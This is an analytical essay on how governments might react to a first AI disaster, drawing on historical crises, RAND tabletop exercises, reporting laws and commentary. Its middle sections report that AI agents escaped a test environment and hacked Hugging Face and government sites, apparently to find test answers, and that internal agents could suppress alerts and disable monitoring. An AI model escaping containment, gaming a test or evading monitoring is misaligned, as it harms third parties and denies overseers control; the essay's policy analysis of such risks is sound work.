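Domestic checks worked best when people outside the government could quickly test its claims, as in Madrid. They were weak where the opposition wanted to be at least as tough as the government, as in Israel and in India in 2025. The strength of a leader's emergency powers may matter too. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers democracies since 1816, found that stronger emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict. Because countries that expect conflict may also give their leaders more power, the study used the level of detail in each constitution to isolate the effect of the powers. This method works only if constitutional detail has no other connection with conflict, which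 is hard to confirm.

Outside pressure is one of the best-supported explanations for why similar attacks end differently. Germany held Austria-Hungary back in the winter of 1912 and encouraged it in 1914, and American diplomats helped to stop India from going to war in 2002. But the effect of outside pressure is easy to exaggerate, because mediators like to claim credit and a government that has already decided not to fight may find it convenient to say that its allies insisted.

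With about ten cases and five possible causes, several explanations would fit equally well. The cases were also chosen because they ended differently. The evidence on outside pressure and military options is somewhat stronger because each changed while the enemy stayed the same. But Serbia was also larger and more confident in 1914 than in 1912, and India had a much bigger economy and a more nationalist government in 2025 than in 2008.

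## What do writers on AI conclude from these precedents?

Most writers who apply this history to AI reason from one or two famous cases, and their predictions depend heavily on which cases they choose. Those who start from Iraq expect a small group of officials to exploit a first AI disaster, while those who start from COVID-19 expect governments to learn very little from it. Others hope it will lead to useful new rules, or think a rival state will be blamed.

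Many of these writers call such a disaster a "warning shot", meaning an event that shows how dangerous AI could become while there is still time to act. Many also believe that AI systems far more capable than humans could kill everyone, and they want governments to stop companies from building them. They would therefore see an international halt after a disaster as sensible, while someone who predicts the same halt but doubts the danger would call it a wild overreaction.

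### A prepared group takes over

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, makes the fullest argument from that precedent. He says he is no expert and that he relied on some reading, conversations with AI models and the views of one national security professional.

He begins with the rivalry inside Bush's administration before 9/11, when the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were competing for influence with cautious diplomats and with colleagues who cared more about Russia, China or domestic policy. The attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, but they seemed to confirm the first group's broader view that hostile states were dangerous and that America should use its power. This was enough to make that group dominant.

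Shlegeris also argues that elites chose the response. Americans were not calling for an invasion of Iraq until the administration began to argue for one. The idea needed only a loose connection to the attacks, a plausible justification and support among the right officials. Those officials were also thinking about much bigger attacks than the one they had suffered, especially biological and chemical ones. He sees no similar reaction to COVID-19 or the 1918 flu, and someone he consulted thought people respond to disease differently from other threats. Finally, the administration carried out its policy badly, for example by dismissing most of Iraq's army, and the failure later damaged politicians who had supported the war.

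Shlegeris concludes that an AI disaster could make possible extreme policies that do little about what went wrong. For example, a terrorist's misuse of AI might give power to people who mainly worry about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves and then take over. Those people might choose bad policies or carry them out terribly. Shlegeris works on preventing an AI takeover himself, so he is partly warning people who share his concerns.

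One reader objected that Shlegeris had left out oil, and quoted General John Abizaid, a former American commander in the Middle East: "Of course it's about oil; we can't really deny that." If oil was the main motive, the Iraq war is weaker evidence of what a group with a ready-made programme can do. The evidence that it was the main motive is weak, but oil may explain why some options were never considered. Another reader noted that 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, yet no official had a plan to invade Saudi Arabia, because losing its oil would have wrecked the American economy. After an AI disaster, officials might likewise never consider switching off systems that banks and hospitals depend on.

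Another objection was that an AI accident would have no villain. The reader who raised it expected a response more like the one to the 2018 bridge collapse in Genoa, after which Italians argued about blame but did not transform how they pay for infrastructure. The objection seems right for accidents, since every war examined earlier had an enemy to fight, but it does not apply to an attack by a terrorist who uses AI.

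Readers who accepted the analogy worried that nobody had good plans for a government to adopt. One recalled the State Department's pre-war planning for Iraq, which the Pentagon largely ignored. Another guessed that policymakers in a crisis look at three options at most, so a plan is useful only if they already know about it. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for governments to build the ability to halt AI development everywhere, but its list of about 400 unanswered research questions includes how to respond to an AI emergency and learn the right lessons from it.

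Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who lead the campaign for a halt, draw a more hopeful lesson from Iraq. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, much as Bush's officials used 9/11 to justify invading Iraq. That would require people in governments around the world to have prepared beforehand.

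The Iraq War cannot be used to test this theory, because the theory was based on it. The war also fits the theory less neatly than Shlegeris implies. In the first week after the September 11 attacks, Bush decided against invading Iraq, and most historians do not count Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld as neoconservatives. The Korean War fits best, because it led Truman to fund NSC-68, an existing plan that went far beyond Korea.

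The Balkan crisis of 1912–13 fits least well. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff was eager for war, but Germany held the country back, which shows that a prepared group still has to persuade whoever can stop it.

### Heavy-handed rules and exaggerated fears

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in the Breaking Defense article *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists are most likely to use AI for ordinary attacks with guns and explosives. Better information can make such attacks much deadlier. The Boston Marathon bombers of 2013 built small, crude devices from instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers of 1995 had learned from military training and weapons manuals, and their bomb killed 168 people.

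Brobst writes that Americans already dislike AI, so a major attack could bring "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations". His examples are government control of the filters that stop models from answering dangerous questions, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, and limits on who may distribute models. He fears that such rules would help China. Companies also expect trouble, and *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes their preparations.

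Most of the rules on Brobst's list would be ordinary regulation, not escalation. Surveillance is the exception, and Brobst himself recommends something close to what he fears. He wants AI companies to help the police find accounts used for illicit purposes, even if what the users typed broke no company rule. The users might notice little difference between this and a government surveillance programme.

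In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian treat surveillance as a greater danger than terrorists' use of AI. They expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to transform terrorism. But governments can now use AI to transcribe and translate phone calls and give each one a threat score. Such scores produce many false alarms because terrorists are so rare. If 100 terrorists live among 10 million people, a system that judges 99 percent of people correctly will flag 99 of the terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people.

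After an AI-enabled attack, frightened officials could turn to the same kind of system that had helped the attacker, whereas the technology that governments used for surveillance after 9/11 had little to do with the attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian also warn that fake videos could spread false accusations before anyone has checked the facts. A false accusation spread without AI in 2013, when amateur investigators online wrongly named a student as one of the Boston bombers.

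Peter Bergen's article for CTC Sentinel is mainly a history of exaggerated fears about terrorists' weapons. The invasion of Iraq brought some of Saddam's former officials together with al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. The explosions killed people, but the gas apparently did not. Islamic State later ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. One gunman in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

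Even so, Bergen thinks the danger is now real. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. In a test of 27 AI models, 15 gave information about weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave real help with planning or making such weapons. He also finds the alarm more credible because it comes from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians.

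The last argument is weak, because company leaders can benefit from making their products sound powerful. The tests are better evidence, but they measured only what information a user could get from the models. An attacker would still have to make the weapon work, which Aum Shinrikyo's scientists largely failed to do. But past failures don't mean that future attackers will fail too. Bergen quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable", a mistake American officials made before 9/11.

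### Could a disaster lead to useful rules?

Some people in the industry seem to think that only a disaster will make governments act. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says the chief executive of an AI company told him privately that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine, because governments would then regulate. Russell told this story in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* and Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He does not name the executive, and the story is evidence of only one executive's view.

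Chernobyl partly supports the executive's view. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. But the Soviet authorities had hidden the accident from the world for two days, and neither treaty required safer reactors.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a visible AI disaster could make it easier for governments to require oversight or limit the release of models, because they find it hard to justify rules against a danger that experts only predict. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". Since governments could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, it recommends deciding how to respond before one happens and people panic.

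*Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* cites the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a precedent. Its launch in 1957 alarmed Americans without hurting anyone, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled. The example is awkward for people who want to slow AI down, because the United States responded by speeding up its science, space programme and missiles.

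Others reject the idea of waiting for a disaster. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* says that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and calls it awful to hope for a disaster. *Warning Shots*, an August 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that past disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were seldom at stake. AI could kill them too, and once they understand this they may treat it as seriously as a possible war. The post points out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off.

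They did, but they responded by trying to build the bomb first. One reader also doubted that abstract arguments would persuade many people, because most change such beliefs only after a visceral experience. This reader thought vivid fictional scenarios might persuade them without a real disaster.

Among the historical cases, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill best supports the hope that a disaster will lead to useful regulation, because it had one obvious culprit. An AI disaster might lead to similarly useful regulation if investigators could trace it to one company's careless decision.

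The anthrax letters fit worst, because the biodefence boom that followed gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine something similar with AI. If a terrorist used AI to cause a pandemic, companies might say they must hurry to build better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, companies might say the solution is a model too clever to be fooled.

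### A rival state takes the blame

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that also favours a halt, considers an adversary that uses AI to attack American infrastructure such as power or water supplies. This would probably happen during a wider crisis, and Americans would then be angry at the adversary instead of the technology. They might also want more AI for their own defence. Anthropic argued for this after hackers misused its model Claude in 2025, saying that the abilities that had helped the hackers also made Claude crucial for stopping such attacks.

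*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, two rivals race to build artificial general intelligence, and the winner gets nearly everything. If the technology causes a catastrophe, both suffer the same loss, *D*, no matter who built it. Each side compares its expected payoffs from leading the race and from following. A smaller disaster may convince both that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* lowers both payoffs equally, so it cancels out and neither side has a new reason to slow down.

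The result is worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. In its view, going first cuts the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × *D*. If a disaster doubles its estimate of *D*, this reason for racing doubles too. In the model, a disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough to produce rules that change the incentives, for example by making developers pay for harm or share their winnings.

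This argument assumes that the disaster changes only what people believe about *D*. If a government's own system caused the harm, the government's confidence in that system might fall from 90 percent to 70. By the same arithmetic, it would then do better to let the rival go first. Kennedy and Khrushchev learned something like this in 1962, when each saw how easily he could lose control of his own forces.

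Blaming a nuclear-armed rival for an AI disaster would be especially dangerous. In RUSI's *25 Years After 9/11. The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse* (2026), Tim Willasey-Wilsey argues that the next great shock will most likely be the use of a nuclear weapon. He considers the debate about AI in nuclear decisions secondary, since a bad decision would be just as deadly whether a human or a machine made it. He also thinks AI could help prevent shocks by spotting terrorist plots or speeding up vaccine development.

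Willasey-Wilsey hardly discusses how governments would respond, but he gives an example of how little time they may have. A retired Pakistani officer told him that when India fired eleven cruise missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, Pakistan had 25 seconds to consider what the attack meant. In August 1964, Johnson's advisers had about ten hours between the first message from the Gulf of Tonkin doubting the reported attack and the president's televised announcement, and they still wrongly concluded that the attack had happened.

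Austria-Hungary in 1914 best fits the prediction about a blamed rival. It declared war on Serbia although its own investigator had found no proof that Serbia's government was involved in the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. COVID-19 fits only partly, because many Americans blamed China but few wanted a war.

Madrid fits this pattern worst, because the police undermined the accusation against ETA within three days. Investigators of an AI-enabled attack might find that harder, because the essential records could belong to a company that had deleted them or, as *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* suggests, would prefer to conceal the misuse.

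### Why a disaster might change little

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, which Soares published in October 2022, is still the best statement of this view. In early 2021 he had told people worried about AI to treat the pandemic as a practice run by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them.

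Soares thought this should have been far easier than restraining AI. The pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research made nobody rich, governments often paid for it, and he believed that only a handful of scientists really wanted it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet campaigners against the research had achieved "approximately nothing". Anyone who expects governments to respond sensibly to an AI disaster, he wrote, must explain why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

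In the first reply, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that COVID-19 is only one example. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope, because a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Someone else pointed out that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, although many had good reason to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading and could put pressure on smaller states. Another participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", but almost every large country and company wants AI.

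Some replies suggested that governments might not have to invent much, because they already know how to impose sanctions, fund computing and break up large companies. But those tools could just as easily speed up a race. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, one commenter objected that Soares seemed to have expected governments to be rational and then despaired when they were not. Another thought a disaster might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years.

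Another weakness of Soares's example is that nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so governments never had to admit that the research had killed anyone. He and Yudkowsky answer that even a small chance that it did should have been enough for a ban. They also acknowledge that by August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though there was still hardly any international agreement.

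Not everyone thinks governments did too little about COVID-19. *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) likens the present alarm about AI to a panic over the virus. The prediction that little will change fits governments' efforts to prevent another pandemic much better than it fits their response during COVID-19.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives a more general account of why a disaster might achieve nothing, by setting out eight conditions for a useful response:

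- the disaster has to be likely enough to happen
- it has to come early enough for a response to work
- people have to feel its effects
- it has to be sudden
- it has to surprise people
- they have to believe that AI caused it
- they have to turn against AI development instead of wanting more of it
- someone has to have a credible policy ready

The sixth condition concerns belief, and people can act on a false belief, as they did after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. They can also fail to believe something true. For example, a virus designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's role. A pandemic might also fail the seventh condition, because people would want AI to help develop vaccines.

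If disruptive cyberattacks become more common and gradually more severe, people may get used to them. In one such attack in 2021, criminals targeted the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the shutdown caused shortages and panic buying.

People may also disagree about whether an incident was a warning or a minor bug. In a remark quoted beneath *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Soares and Yudkowsky add that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could say that it was not evidence about stronger ones.

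Even a company that took the warning seriously might not know what to fix. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes. AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they usually cannot explain exactly what went wrong inside it.

Governments may also react too late. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. The necessary computer chips could spread too widely, better algorithms could make powerful systems easier to build, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model that nobody can recall. He thinks it may be impossible to know when that point has come, so he recommends cheap precautions now. Congress faced no such deadline after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, because it could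 still regulate the oil industry the following year.

Soares doubts that governments would respond wisely to an AI disaster. COVID-19 fits this prediction best, but he based the prediction on it, so it can't count as a test. American school shootings are a better test, because they repeatedly dominate politics but seldom change policy. The response to 9/11 does not contradict him, because a large but foolish response would also fit his prediction.

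The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case for Sandberg's rule, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a nuclear test ban afterward despite their hostility. The rule still partly holds, since the treaty let both keep testing underground.

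## What would be different about an AI disaster, and what has been prepared?

No single AI-enabled event appears to have killed or injured dozens of people by early December 2026. This excludes wars, in which armies already use AI to help choose targets. The threshold comes from Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* defines an AI incident as a catastrophe if it could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. In October 2026, Curi reported for the news site Axios that AI company executives were still preparing for a first catastrophe.

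A lower threshold might change the answer. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. Florida has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a complaint that treats the chatbot as a defective product, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. These cases depend on how much the chatbot influenced what a person did.

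The best evidence about a larger disaster therefore comes from simulations, and from a break-in in July 2026 that hurt nobody.

### Who did it?

On the afternoon of 9/11, early signs pointed to al-Qaeda. After an AI-enabled attack, officials might not know whether to blame a foreign government, a criminal or an AI system that nobody had told to attack. Even correct clues could mislead them. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese-developed models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker also asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data. An investigator who knew only the hacker's country and the origin of the main models might have suspected the Chinese government, although neither fact would show that it was involved.

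The research organisation RAND studied this problem by running a two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, with a facilitator as national security adviser. In the scenario's first half, they learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Twenty-six people also died in the 2025 Pahalgam attack, after which India and Pakistan fought for four days.

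Participants discussed three main suspects, and each implied a different response.

| Suspect | Response | What the United States would want from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | To deter or defeat it |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | To join the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | To cooperate closely |

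Participants regarded these options as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Knowing the most likely suspect would not be enough to choose between them. Suppose officials thought there was a 50 percent chance that China was responsible, a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI was, and a 20 percent chance that terrorists were. If they mobilised against China as the leading suspect, there would be a 50 percent chance that they were wrong, and in that case they would drive away a country whose help the United States needed.

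In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. In a real crisis, a government might respond in less than a week, before it knew the cause. Congress authorised force three days after 9/11, and in 1964 Johnson ordered air strikes within hours of a reported attack that had not happened.

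Participants also feared further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. The Reichstag fire was out before the cabinet met, but an AI agent might still be attacking while ministers argued about who had sent it, and people could die while they waited for proof.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But participants doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and private companies, some of them foreign, built and ran most of those systems. In the second half they also looked for ways to attack the rogue agent, from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic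 pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

The exercise shows how attribution would shape a response, but not how often a government would get the attribution wrong. Its designers had decided in advance that a rogue AI was responsible. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those took part in the same run. No participant faced an angry public or an election. Officials in a real crisis might find it harder to keep three explanations in mind.

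RAND has since run other exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in the series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had backed an AI model that criminals then used for cyberattacks. A government that had promoted the model would have a motive to blame somebody else.

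### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. California says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that about 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt.

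It took time to learn even the basic facts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers publish reports |
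| 25 September | News emerges that OpenAI's agents had also targeted US government websites |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack. Most failed, but the agents gradually found a way in. A human team would have struggled to try so many approaches in a few days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face first turned to leading AI models to make sense of all this activity, but their safety filters blocked much of the analysis. The company then had to use a less restricted model on its own computers.

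Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system before the company knew who was responsible. By then, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, while investigating a breach of its own systems, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

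Attribution took five days from the first disclosure and depended on the company responsible recognising the agents as its own and admitting it. The delay did little harm in this case. If the agents had shut down hospitals during a crisis over Taiwan, five days would have been long enough for the United States to accuse China and begin to act on the accusation. A company that feared ruin might also have taken longer to come forward.

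The outside researchers were two staff members of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is much better than a company's word alone, but they could work there only with OpenAI's permission.

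METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, these would require the ability to run the models and reproduce their behaviour, complete records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. Only the developer can provide most of this, and even its records may have gaps. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI found in the autumn that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

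In 1964 the government that wanted to act on the crucial evidence also controlled it, through the National Security Agency. After an AI disaster, it could sometimes help if a private company held the evidence, because the company might prove that a government's accusation was false. But a company whose own model caused the harm would have a strong incentive to blame foreign hackers.

### How governments reacted

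The official response so far has consisted mainly of inquiries and lawsuits. On 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania attorney general's office, said that OpenAI had "released" the model, although the company had been testing it internally. The error is small, but an investigator would look in very different places for a public product and an unreleased one.

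More incidents came to light in September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that agents had reached data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

In his lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and is a "public nuisance", a legal term for interference with the rights of a whole community. He says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages instead of full details. OpenAI replies that it has investigated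 openly, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those demands probably matter more than the fines, which are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, though a different way of counting might make the total much larger.

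Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds it unclear whether existing US law makes a company liable when its AI agents hack somebody on their own. One difficulty is that the main federal law against hacking was written for people who mean to break in. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The response included no escalation and looks more like the one to an industrial accident, with a known American company to sue and no foreign enemy. But it is weak evidence of what would have happened if people had died, or if the culprit had still been unknown after a week.

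### Reporting laws and a proposed US incident regime

Several governments now expect developers to report serious incidents. The table gives the deadlines that Zhang and colleagues describe.

| Rule | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | Applies from January 2027 |
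| EU code of practice | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with EU law |

A report helps only if somebody can act on it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) objects that these laws assume a government can find the culprit, contain the damage and repair it, but don't say how.

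In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) tries to fill that gap for the United States, borrowing from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find serious software flaws, and an amateur then used it to find one, the developer would have to report this even if nobody was harmed.

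The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their security. This would give investigators a legal right to much of the evidence that California says it could not get.

The Hugging Face break-in exposes two weaknesses in Ortega's plan. The plan covers only models that a company has released to the public, and OpenAI was still testing its agents. The 24 hours for reporting an incident would also begin only when the company discovered it, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after the attack had ended. Extending the plan to internal testing would solve the first problem, but companies would also need better monitoring to discover incidents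 sooner.

### China's emergency framework

China has done more than most countries to include AI in its general emergency planning. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

Under Chinese law, officials handle an emergency in four phases: they try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for warning signs, respond and rescue people, and rebuild. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI, in guidelines that sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend that companies monitor what users ask and what models answer, prepare for emergencies, and review their performance afterwards.

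Zhang and colleagues think the early phases need more work. Existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic dangers and to commit in advance to safety measures they will take if a model becomes too capable. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

A ready-made chain of command could save time in a disaster, but it could also help officials hide one. Chinese rules already require AI services that can influence public opinion to register and to uphold "core socialist values". In 2022, officials in Henan turned COVID health codes red to stop a protest. If an AI disaster began in China, officials could use the monitoring that detected it to suppress news of it, and foreign governments would then have more reason to suspect an attack.

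### A study of what governments would need

Governments usually prepare for the risks they consider most likely. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this fails for AI because nobody can estimate the probabilities. Britain's official risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease, such as COVID-19, that people could spread without symptoms.

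In their August 2026 study, they instead examined which capabilities a government would need across many possible crises. They collected 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For each pairing of a scenario and a capability, a rater judges whether the capability is relevant, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, whether anything else could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

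The full matrix has 1,820 pairs, but the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. In this small pilot, all but one of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. Existing institutions could handle some of the work in biological and cyber crises but looked much weaker against loss of control and concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so one missing capability could make the response fail.

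Bringing institutions together quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. The researchers consider this ranking tentative, and the ratings assume a generally competent government rather than measuring a real one. But the ranking suggests deciding in advance which office would lead the response to each type of crisis, a first step that the researchers recommend and that requires few resources.

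### Company plans and Anthropic's draft bill

The October 2026 stories about AI companies planning for a catastrophe came from Curi's report of 9 October. Curi wrote that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they thought it would happen within six to twelve months.

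Much of this planning is political. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress and shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they want their proposals ready before a policy window opens. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The report relies largely on unnamed insiders, so it is better evidence that companies are worried than of how well they could contain a disaster.

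In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash".

Such a test would make it harder for a president to shut down a company on a pretext. But the government might need the company's own records to prove its case, and by the time a risk was clearly imminent, a judge might have only hours to decide. A court order would also do little about models that people anywhere can download and run.

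### Who would prevent a war or an abuse of power?

Most of these preparations are meant to limit the immediate harm, and fewer deal with what governments might do afterward to each other or to their own citizens.

| Preparation | Immediate harm | Escalation between states | Abuse of emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting laws | Warn the authorities | Help only if a report identifies the culprit in time | Little effect |
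| Ortega's incident regime | Reporting and containment | Could speed up attribution | Gives an agency new powers |
| China's framework | Monitoring, rescue and recovery | Little effect | Could aid censorship |
| Mengesha and colleagues' study | Identifies missing capabilities | Favours joint action with other countries | Includes scenarios about concentration of power |
| RAND participants' proposals | Targeted shutdowns and backup systems | A private channel to China, and ways to deter opportunistic attacks | Raised civil rights concerns about shutdown switches |
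| Company planning | Some exercises | None reported | Aims to influence later laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Lets the government block a model | Little effect | Requires proof in court |

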